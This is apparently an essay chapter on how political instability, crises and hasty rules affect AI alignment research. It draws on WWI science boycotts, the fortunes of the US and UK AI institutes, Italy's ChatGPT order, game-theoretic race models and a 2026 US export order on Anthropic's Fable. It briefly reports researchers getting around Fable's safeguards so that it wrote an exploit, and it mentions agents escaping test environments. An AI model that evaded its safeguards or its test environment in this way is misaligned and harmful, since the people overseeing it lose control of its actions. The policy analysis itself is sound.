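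Instability also shortens planning horizons. Suppose a research programme must run for five years to be useful. With a 10% chance of cancellation each year, it has a 59% chance of lasting that long. If the annual risk rises to 30%, that chance falls to 17%, while a one-year project's chance of finishing falls only from 90% to 70%. In unstable times, a sensible research director will therefore favour quick tests of current models over slower work on how people could oversee systems more capable than themselves.

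Even an orderly election can disrupt research. In August 2024, Britain's new Labour government shelved an £800 million supercomputer that its Conservative predecessor had promised the University of Edinburgh. It revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million, but for the ten months in between, researchers could not plan experiments that needed the machine.

In an emergency, a government may also take over a project or use special powers to control it. The US Army took charge of atomic bomb research in 1942, and the people best able to judge the technology had no effective way to object. The Manhattan Project eventually employed more than 130,000 people, most of whom knew only their own part of the work. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly stated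 terms. The petition went through the Army and apparently never reached Truman.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's models. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) links the restrictions to a dispute involving the Pentagon. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle between presidential advisers and other people close to Trump. CAISI, the government's own AI testing centre, had apparently examined one of the models days before it went offline, but its findings had little influence. The case shows that a government can stop a frontier model quickly, which would be valuable if the model had failed a safety test. But developers might conclude from this dispute that good relations with the White House matter more than good test results.

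Funding can disappear just as suddenly. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its Future Fund, a large new funder of AI safety research, collapsed with it. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Fraud caused that collapse, but a financial crisis could also leave researchers without the money they were promised.

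Chips depend on long supply chains, which war can break. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 halted production at two companies that made about half of the world's neon for chipmaking lasers. Chipmakers kept working because they had neon in stock and could buy more from other suppliers, but they could not replace Taiwan's factories so easily.

In a chip shortage, universities and non-profits that rent computing power would immediately face higher prices, while a large developer could keep using the chips it owns. But its safety researchers would have to compete for those chips with teams whose products bring in revenue. OpenAI reportedly failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised even without a crisis, so there is little reason to expect developers to protect safety researchers' share during one.

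### When science split into two camps

The most detailed measurements of how political conflict affects scientific exchange come from the First World War. After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost most of their contact with scientists in the Central countries, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used this break to test how much researchers depend on ideas from abroad.

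Before the First World War, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Iaria and colleagues also examined references in 160 leading journals. The share of references to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to references to research from home. References to the enemy's pre-war work did not fall as much, which suggests that scientists had not seen the newer results, rather than refused to cite them.

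To find out whether this harmed research, the study compared fields that had relied on the best foreign work, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research from their own country, such as American biology. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Both groups lived in the same country during the same war, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the difference. The result also holds without chemists, who were the most involved in developing weapons.

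Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the most-cited 3%. Losses were also much larger, in absolute terms, among scientists who had been more productive than average.

Anyone can now read a published paper within seconds, so a split today would mainly cut off unpublished exchanges between researchers, such as conversations about failed experiments, visits to each other's laboratories and joint tests of new models. Frontier developers already keep much of this secret, so there is less exchange to lose than there was in 1914.

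The losses would also be uneven. Many of the best-known alignment teams work in the United States and Britain, so Chinese researchers would probably be in the biochemists' position and American researchers in the biologists'. Americans would still have reason to worry, since a misaligned system built in China could harm them too.

Recent studies of tension between the United States and China find smaller effects. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn and colleagues compared the careers and publications of ethnically Chinese scientists with those of others. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme, and those who enrolled became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. Researchers in China cited American work less, but their average productivity did not appear to fall. But in the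 United States, rising anti-Chinese sentiment seems to have lowered the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists by 2% to 6%.

That period came before the tightest controls on AI chips, and the averages cover many fields, so exchange may have suffered more in sensitive ones. An article in Social Science Space (2022) reports that collaboration in microelectronics and quantum computing was breaking down because of security concerns on both sides, though it does not quantify the damage.

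None of these studies separates safety research from capability research. If a split slowed both by 30%, researchers would reach each level of capability later, but they would know as much about safety at that point as they would have without the split. The evidence shows that broken exchange slows science, but not that it makes AI more dangerous.

### How government safety institutes fared

The United States and Britain both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The institutes have since fared very differently, although both faced the same AI incidents in 2026. Both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one became CAISI.

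In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post, officials had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Outsiders therefore lost access to new reports like its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models.

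By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that critics worry political pressure could change or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

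The budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has not grown with its work. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in each of three consecutive fiscal years. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million. The Associated Press calculates that CAISI has about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the figure at more than a sixth, probably because it also counts a temporary loan.

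In Britain, the institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. In October 2026 the new Chancellor, John Healey, gave it another £120 million in his first budget, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the government will also spend £40 million on a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

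The British institute did better than the American centre despite having no regulatory powers. Transformer points to the institute's close links with the rest of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The American centre had strong technical staff but weaker political support, and it lost a director because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Two countries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The American centre's troubles also came from domestic politics, and a war or an economic collapse could test both institutes much more severely.

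The United States may yet establish its centre in law. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so and provide $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop a president from dismissing its director or ignoring its results.

### When turbulence buys time

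Turbulence could also make AI safer by slowing capability research. A war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips, and a recession could leave developers unable to pay for larger training runs. Safety researchers would then have more time to study each generation of systems.

Whether a shock helps alignment depends on how much it slows capability research and safety research. If capability research continues at a fraction *a* of its former speed and safety research at a fraction *b*, the amount that safety researchers learn per step in capability is multiplied by *b/a*. Suppose a chip shortage cuts capability research to 60% of its former speed and safety research to 80%. Researchers would then learn a third more about safety for each step in capability. A war that sped up only capability research would mean they learned less per step.

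Chip shortages are the form of turbulence most likely to help alignment work, because training larger models needs huge numbers of chips while some safety research needs few. But developers could keep improving their training methods during the shortage, then apply several years of improvements at once when new chips arrived. Capability might then jump just when safety researchers had the least experience with large models.

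A recession could also make developers more willing to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, developers prefer joint pacing to joint racing once the annual hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress and α − β is profit growth under racing. With g at 0.5 and profit growth at 10%, the cutoff is 5%. If a recession cut profit growth to 6%, the cutoff would fall to 3%, so developers would accept pacing at a lower hazard. But if the recession also cut g to 0.2, the cutoff would be 4.8%, almost as high as before. Protecting safety budgets in a downturn could therefore make a slowdown more attractive, as well as produce more research.

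Past crises give limited reason to hope that turbulence will slow the most advanced work. The Second World War disrupted a great deal of science but sped up nuclear physics, because governments thought a bomb could decide the war. The 2020 recession was severe, yet OpenAI released GPT-3 that June. Work is most likely to continue in a crisis if a government or investor considers it essential, and frontier AI fits that description much better now than in 2020.

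A crisis can also lead to cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis helped produce the hotline and the 1963 test-ban treaty, and the United States and China agreed to their AI dialogue after a summer of AI incidents. Tomasik compares such cases to the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate when they had to solve shared problems. He calls the argument extremely speculative, and he generally expects wars to lead to more wars, as the First World War helped cause the Second.

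How a crisis affects alignment work probably depends a great deal on what or whom people blame for it. Fear of losing control of AI gives rival states a common problem and tends to bring in money for safety, as it did in Britain. An invasion or a trade war makes each state see the other as the problem, which worsens the security dilemma. A crisis unrelated to AI mostly draws attention away from it. Even after a frightening AI incident, lawmakers can undo the benefit by responding with a badly designed rule.

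### Making safety work harder to interrupt

Long-term funding protects research that takes years to produce results. Mint reports that the British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, more than three times its annual budget. The American centre depends on Congress for money each year.

Some evidence suggests that longer funding also improves research. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people for five years at a time and tolerates early failure. These biologists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary government grants, which had shorter cycles and stricter goals. But the study did not test how either group coped with a crisis, and a long grant is no help if the funder collapses, as FTX did, so researchers also need more than one funder.

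When alignment work is spread across several countries, no single government can stop all of it. Transformer notes that the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, the American centre. Outside testing thus still produced public results while CAISI was in difficulty. Spreading the work also duplicates some of it and creates more places from which a spy could steal a model.

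The British institute still depends on access to American models, which a future export restriction could cut off. British ministers have begun to worry about dependence more generally, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) cites it as a reason to fund chip design in Edinburgh. That may help in the long run, but it does not give Britain a factory to make the chips.

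Regular contact between scientists can keep some exchange going when governments stop talking. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought American and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons, and participants helped work out how states could verify a test ban. Their influence on the 1963 test ban treaty is hard to separate from that of the Cuban missile crisis. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have regularly brought together leading Chinese and Western AI scientists. These meetings could help researchers trust a warning from the other side, though they cannot replace access to each other's unpublished results.

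The First World War shows how much keeping such contacts open can matter. No German mathematicians attended the international congresses of 1920 and 1924. In 1928, two years after the boycott ended, Germany sent 106, the largest delegation after the host country's. Exchange recovered quickly once scientists allowed it, but only after a break of more than a decade. At the current speed of AI development, a break that long would be too long for alignment research.

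Crisis exercises can show officials what would go wrong in a real emergency. Britain drew 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, its 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, but by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight. The exercise had shown that social care might be overwhelmed, yet care homes were among the places that suffered most from Covid-19. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that Britain is now preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. A useful exercise for such incidents would test whether officials can reach a developer at night, understand its evidence and get a system switched off. A named person would then have a deadline for fixing whatever failed.

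## How AI rules made in haste go wrong

A fast rule is hasty only if nobody has examined it properly and it is hard to correct. Twice, a government has restricted a leading AI product within days of a scare and lifted the restriction within weeks.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to *Raccolta illecita di dati, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) by the Italian news agency AGI. Ten days later, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency power to stop OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

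The authority's board met OpenAI by video on 5 April and ratified the order on 8 April. Three days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante offered to lift the ban if, by 30 April, OpenAI explained how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use and correct false statements about themselves, and asked users their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023) reported. The company also gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

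One official had stopped a popular product almost overnight, and Antonio (2023), a contributor to an Italian mailing list, complained that the order gave no reason for such urgency. The Garante acted fast but was not very hasty, since it was applying a European privacy law that legislators had debated for years, and it corrected its order within 12 days.

The Garante's emergency action changed OpenAI's product in four weeks, but its ordinary procedure was less successful. After a 19-month formal investigation, it fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, annulled the fine in March 2026. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland in February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary. It decided only this first of OpenAI's ten objections, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome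 annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains, so nobody knows whether the fine was justified. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

### The American order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was meant for the public. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail and that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real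 time, so it cut off access for everyone.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their method, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

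The Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and a "significant compute allocation" for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company would report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

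Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in calling the danger small. The government never published its evidence. Officials who hear that a model with unusual hacking ability has a flaw in its safeguards can't be sure within an afternoon that the flaw is harmless. If there was a real chance of serious attacks, going 18 days without a new product was a modest sacrifice.

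Even so, this order was hastier than the Italian one. A ban on foreigners does not fit the danger, because an American, or anyone with one of the other models, could have used the same method. The government also had no procedure for correcting itself. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Gold (2026) concluded in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the episode underscored the lack of a consistent regulatory framework for AI. A developer that wants to avoid the same treatment still can't look up the standard its safeguards must meet.

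### How a crisis becomes law

The Yale law professor Roberta Romano has studied hasty regulation in American finance, where crises are frequent and well documented. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes a pattern that Romano thinks major US financial laws always follow. After a crisis, Congress acts while little is known about the causes and adopts a ready-made solution that fits the problem badly. The law's flaws are then hard to fix because so many people in the American system can block a change.

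The political scientist John Kingdon called the short opportunity to change policy after a crisis a *policy window*. Voters are paying attention, opponents are on the defensive, and politicians know that this won't last. There is no time to write something new, so people who already have a draft have an advantage.

Two American laws show how lawmakers can respond to a crisis before they have good evidence. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud in June 2002, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act five weeks later. Romano argued in 2005 that the act's rules on corporate governance were mostly old proposals that the available research did not support. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress set up a commission to establish the causes, but passed the Dodd–Frank Act six months before the commission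 reported.

In both AI cases, regulators used a power they already had, and that power shaped the result. The Garante enforces privacy law, so its conditions were about notices, consent and age. The US government was worried about hacking, but it used export controls, which distinguish between Americans and foreigners, so its rule was based on nationality.

Romano's critics accept that crises often lead to laws but dispute how regular the pattern is and how bad the laws are. Romano (2024), in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, restated the theory as a claim that Congress "invariably" tightens regulation after a financial crisis, adding new laws to old ones. The economist Francesco Trebbi, in *Discussion of "Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law"* (2024), observed that the theory is demanding because it requires several strong regularities to hold at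 once. Part of the evidence measures strictness from the wording of laws, which can show how much a law demands but not whether it works. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes that panic is the main cause of these laws, and a major law deregulating American banks was passed in 1999 without a crisis.

A law passed in a crisis can also be good, and a ready-made draft is dangerous mainly if nobody has examined it. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Several states had already tried deposit insurance, with poor results, so lawmakers had some experience to draw on.

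John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, disagreed with Romano in 2012. He argued that a crisis is the only time when the public cares enough to overcome the financial industry's lobbying. Romano expects too much regulation to accumulate, but Coffee expects the industry to get the rules weakened or left unenforced once public attention fades. AI rules have so far followed Coffee's pattern more closely.

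### Too early to know, too late to change

Waiting for better information has its own problem, known as the *Collingridge dilemma* after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, society can easily change a technology's course but can't tell what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

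For example, a city in 1905 could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but nobody could have predicted suburbs that people cannot live in without driving. A city that wants fewer cars today has to move homes, shops and jobs, or build a new transport system.

The dilemma applies to AI because a rule written before a danger appears will probably describe it wrongly. A legislature in 2020, for example, might have concentrated on biased predictions and missed agents that escape their test environments. But if lawmakers wait until such agents are common, hospitals and banks may already rely on them, and governments may be unwilling to switch them off.

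Rules also become harder to change as they age. A threshold is easy to revise in its first month, but after five years developers have organised their training around it, auditors sell services based on it, and other countries have copied it. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a reason to care about how easily a rule can be changed, not a general argument for either acting or waiting.

### Wrong targets and blocked research

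A hasty rule can harm alignment by relying on the wrong measure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. Both thresholds were based on the assumption that more capable models would need more training compute. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than the weaker GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by improving the later stages of training than by enlarging the first. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered only the weaker model.

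This did little damage in practice. Both models are probably above the EU's threshold, and the European Commission can revise the figure or designate a smaller model as risky. Compute is also a useful measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A compute threshold is a reasonable first filter for choosing which models to examine. It becomes a danger to alignment if officials treat every model below it as safe, because that gives developers a reason to look for methods that keep their models under the threshold.

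A rule can also hinder people trying to make AI safer. The June order barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic's foreign employees presumably include some who work on safety. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. If the order applied to the institute's British staff, as the wording suggests, one of the best outside testers lost access to Fable just when somebody had reported a fault in it.

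That interruption lasted 18 days, but a law can discourage research for years. In 2001 the US recording industry warned the computer scientist Edward Felten that he might face a lawsuit if he published flaws in its technology for protecting music. A 1998 copyright law forbade people to get around such protections, and its exception for encryption research did not clearly cover his work. Felten withdrew his paper from one conference and presented it at another four months later, after the industry said it would not sue. Congress had not passed the law in a panic, so the case shows only how a law can discourage research, not the effects of haste. No government has banned the training of deceptive AI models, but if a frightened legislature did, it could hinder alignment researchers in a similar way, since they sometimes train such models to learn how to detect deception.

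### Paperwork and unequal burdens

Legislators in a hurry tend to ask for documents, because officials can quickly check whether a document exists. Italy's conditions included an *age gate* that relied on the age users typed in, so a ten-year-old could get past it by entering a false birth year. The Garante knew this and demanded a plan for proper age verification by the end of May, but OpenAI could meet the first deadline with a form that protected few children.

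In alignment, the worry is that safety staff will spend their time writing reports instead of finding faults. If a developer has 20 people who can test a model for deception, and a new law requires documents that take up five of them, it loses a quarter of its testing unless it hires more people. Nobody has measured whether this happens at AI companies. Reporting rules could also help find faults, because a developer must run tests before it can describe them, and outsiders can criticise a public report. Much depends on whether the law makes developers report results, such as how often a model deceived its testers, or only state that they have a policy.

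Rules may also hold back careful developers more than careless ones. For 18 days in June, the order stopped customers from using Fable but left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 on sale, although Anthropic says both could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's safeguards were as strong as it claims, some users will have moved to models with weaker ones, though nobody has published figures on where its customers went. But the government soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 as well.

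Critics make a related objection to pauses, which is that they would be followed by a sudden jump in progress. This objection became popular after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If available compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, then after a two-year ban on larger training runs, developers could train a model with 16 times as much compute as the last one. Without the ban, they would have reached that amount in several steps, and safety researchers could have studied the intermediate systems.

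This *overhang* argument is conjecture too, since no government has ever imposed such a pause. It assumes that companies would keep buying chips they can't use for larger models, and investors might not pay for those chips. It also assumes that developers would be allowed to make the whole jump as soon as the pause ends. A government could prevent that by raising the limit gradually, although one that imposed the pause in a panic might not have planned how to end it. Even with a jump, two more years of research on existing models might be worth more than a few intermediate systems.

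### Rules that do not last

Safety work takes years to plan, so even a good rule can do harm if the government soon withdraws it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced chips, lasted even less time. The Biden administration published it a week before leaving office, without first asking for public comments, and the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days before most of it was due to apply.

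Legislatures have also delayed AI laws they had already passed. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems, and the governor signed it but asked lawmakers to improve it before it took effect. In 2025 they postponed it from February to June 2026. The EU followed in July 2026. According to The National Law Review, it delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for some systems, to December 2027, and by a year for others, to August 2028.

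Developers learn from postponements like these to wait. Suppose preparing for a rule costs a developer $10 million, and being unprepared when it takes effect costs $25 million. Preparing is cheaper on average only if the rule has more than a 40% chance of taking effect on time. A developer that prepared for the Diffusion Rule or for the EU's original deadline spent money earlier than rivals that did nothing. After a few such experiences, developers may not change what they do until the last moment, even when a rule is serious.

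Haste explains only some of these reversals. Biden's order fell because his party lost an election, and a more careful order would probably have fallen too. The EU spent more than three years on its AI Act, and made the narrower mistake of fixing deadlines before anyone had written the technical standards companies needed to comply. The Diffusion Rule is the clearest case of haste, because an outgoing government rushed it out and left its successor to deal with the objections.

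These reversals are also evidence against the last step of Romano's pattern, in which crisis laws are hard to undo. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order alone, while repealing an act of Congress takes both chambers and usually the president. Colorado's law and the EU's were statutes, but legislators delayed them before companies and regulators had done much to adapt to them. An AI rule may be easiest to weaken just before it takes effect, when people can see its costs but have not yet seen any benefit.

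### When safety rules help in a race

The harm described so far has come from badly made rules. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask whether a well-made safety rule always helps, and find that it depends on the race. In their model, two developers compete over many rounds. Taking precautions takes money and time, so a developer that skips them moves s times as fast. But skipping them risks a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that never takes precautions. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it.

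Suppose that the race is short, so the prize matters far more than anything the developers earn along the way. Two careful developers each expect half the prize. Two reckless ones also expect half each, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. The model counts earnings per unit of time, so being careful is better for both if 1 > s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Han and colleagues then let developers copy whichever behaviour earns more. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless developer gets the whole prize against a careful one and half against another reckless one, again s times as fast and with probability 1 − p. If it meets both kinds equally often, carefulness spreads only if 1/2 > (3/2)s(1 − p), or

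p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The second condition is harder to meet, because a reckless developer gains by beating a careful one. If recklessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two cutoffs are about 33% and 78%.

| Probability of a setback | Better for both developers | What developers end up doing | Effect of requiring precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions | Lowers their average earnings |
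| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Skipping precautions | Raises their average earnings |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions | Little or none |

Regulation is therefore useful in the middle range, unnecessary above it and harmful below it. The middle range grows with the number of developers, because one reckless developer can beat all the careful ones. This strengthens the case for regulating frontier AI, where several companies are closely matched.

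In a long race the advice can reverse. The prize is so distant that developers care mostly about what they earn in each round, and careful developers can punish a reckless rival by becoming reckless too. With the paper's usual values and a 10% chance per round that a reckless developer is found out, skipping precautions earns developers more on average as long as the risk this creates is below about 49%. But developers that are careful until provoked prevail once that risk exceeds about 25%. Between those figures, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging more risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

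That recommendation depends on the model measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone else. In a short race where reckless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and each has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, they earn on average 1.2 for every 1 that careful developers earn. If a disaster harms outsiders by more than a careful developer expects to earn from the race, the expected harm outweighs the extra 0.2. A faulty chatbot might do less harm than that, and outsiders might also gain from having the product sooner. A misaligned frontier system could do enormous harm, in which case precautions would be worthwhile in almost every race.

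People may also not adjust their behaviour to the risk as neatly as the model predicts. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants were as reckless at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, although these risks fall into different rows of the table. The experiment's rules differed somewhat from the model's, but the result suggests that a safety rule could be useful even where the danger alone should make developers careful.

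The follow-up study *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) places developers in networks where some have far more influence than others, and again finds that the best behaviour depends on how long the race is. To regulate well, a government would need to know the length of the race, the size of the risk and how much precautions slow development. These are hardest to estimate in the early years, when a rule could do the most good, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma.

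### How developers react to being told

The developers in Han and colleagues' model care only about payoffs, but real developers also have opinions about the rules they have to follow. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes *extrinsic* measures, which impose constraints or incentives from outside, from *intrinsic* ones, which make researchers want to build beneficial AI. Baum argues that people's reactions can determine whether an extrinsic measure works. Dog owners mostly clean up after their dogs because they agree with the law, although the police rarely enforce it. A ban on burning the American flag might lead people to burn more flags, because burning one would become a protest against the ban.

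Baum's examples come from outside AI, and the one about flags relies on a ban that many people believe in but that does not exist. A 2000 study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini offers better evidence. When six Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, about twice as many came late. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a price they could pay without guilt. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

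Engineers at an AI developer who delay a release because they are worried about it might stop doing so if a law told them exactly which tests were enough. A rule they considered foolish might also make them think of safety as something imposed by officials who don't understand the technology. Either change would be hard to reverse.

The reactions in 2026 were milder than that. Anthropic objected to the June order and then asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked the idea of officials choosing the company's customers. Both companies objected to how the government had made its decision but accepted that it had some role. However, these are public statements by companies that need the government's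 goodwill, so they are weak evidence of what engineers think.

### The costs of waiting

A company that expects to lose money from a rule will usually call it hasty, however long legislators have worked on it. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years, although the Commission had proposed the law more than four years earlier. Their complaint about missing standards was specific and valid, which separates a useful objection from a delaying tactic. A critic who cannot name any finding that would make a rule acceptable probably objects to the rule itself, not its timing. The same is probably true of officials who claim that any regulation would mean losing the race to China.

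Delaying regulation can lead to deaths. In 1937, an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for safety, and more than 100 people died. A bill to strengthen the country's weak drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Congress passed it in June 1938, within a year of the deaths, and added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it. The crisis improved a bill that people had already worked on for years.

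Opponents who delay careful rules may therefore end up with worse ones, passed in a panic after a serious AI incident. Suppose such an incident has a 20% chance of happening each year, and a careful law takes two years to write. The chance that an incident comes before the law is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If opponents delay the law by another three years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The American record supports this only in part. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety plans and audits for the largest models. He asked a group of experts for advice instead of rushing through a replacement, and a year later signed a lighter law that relies mainly on disclosure. But Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by June 2026, so when officials became alarmed about Fable, they had only powers written for other purposes. Anthropic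 objected that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. Such a process would still have let officials act the same afternoon, but it would have required them to state what they feared and give the company a way to answer.

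## Rules that can be made quickly and corrected later

A government that can easily undo its mistakes can risk acting before it is certain. Several legal instruments are meant to make this possible, and some American states already use them for AI.

### What the power to correct is worth

Suppose a new safety rule has an even chance of being good or bad. A good rule is worth +10 a year for ten years, and a bad one −10. If the rule is permanent, its expected value is half of +100 plus half of −100, which is zero. If the legislature repeals a bad rule after two years, the loss shrinks from 100 to 20, and the expected value rises to

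(0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 20) = +40.

Repeal can fail, however. If a quarter of bad rules stay in force for the full ten years, the average harm from a bad rule is 40 (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100), and the expected value falls to +30.

Waiting two years before deciding is also worth +40, because half the time the legislature learns that the rule is good and benefits from it for eight years. But this assumes that the legislature always learns the answer by waiting. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble with only eight years left, which is worth +22.5 if a quarter of bad rules still resist repeal. Waiting is then better than acting at once only if the chance of learning the answer is more than about 43%. Some facts, such as how developers react to a rule, are hard to learn before the rule exists.

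The example leaves out irreversible harm, which could come from waiting, if a disaster happened during the two years, or from acting, if a bad rule broke up a good safety team.

### Drafting early and setting an end date

Officials can draft a bill before they need it. After Exercise Cygnus, British officials drafted one for an influenza pandemic. It became a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020, which passed six days after the government introduced it. But police can still misapply a law that was drafted in advance. By May 2020, prosecutors had reviewed 44 charges that police had brought under the act and found all of them wrong.

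A prepared AI bill could give American officials the procedure they lacked in June by setting out in advance who may block a model, what evidence they must give, and how quickly the developer gets a hearing.

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A *review clause* requires someone to examine the law but leaves it in force. The Coronavirus Act had both. Most of its temporary powers expired after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. At the first review, members had 90 minutes to debate and had to accept or reject all the temporary provisions together.

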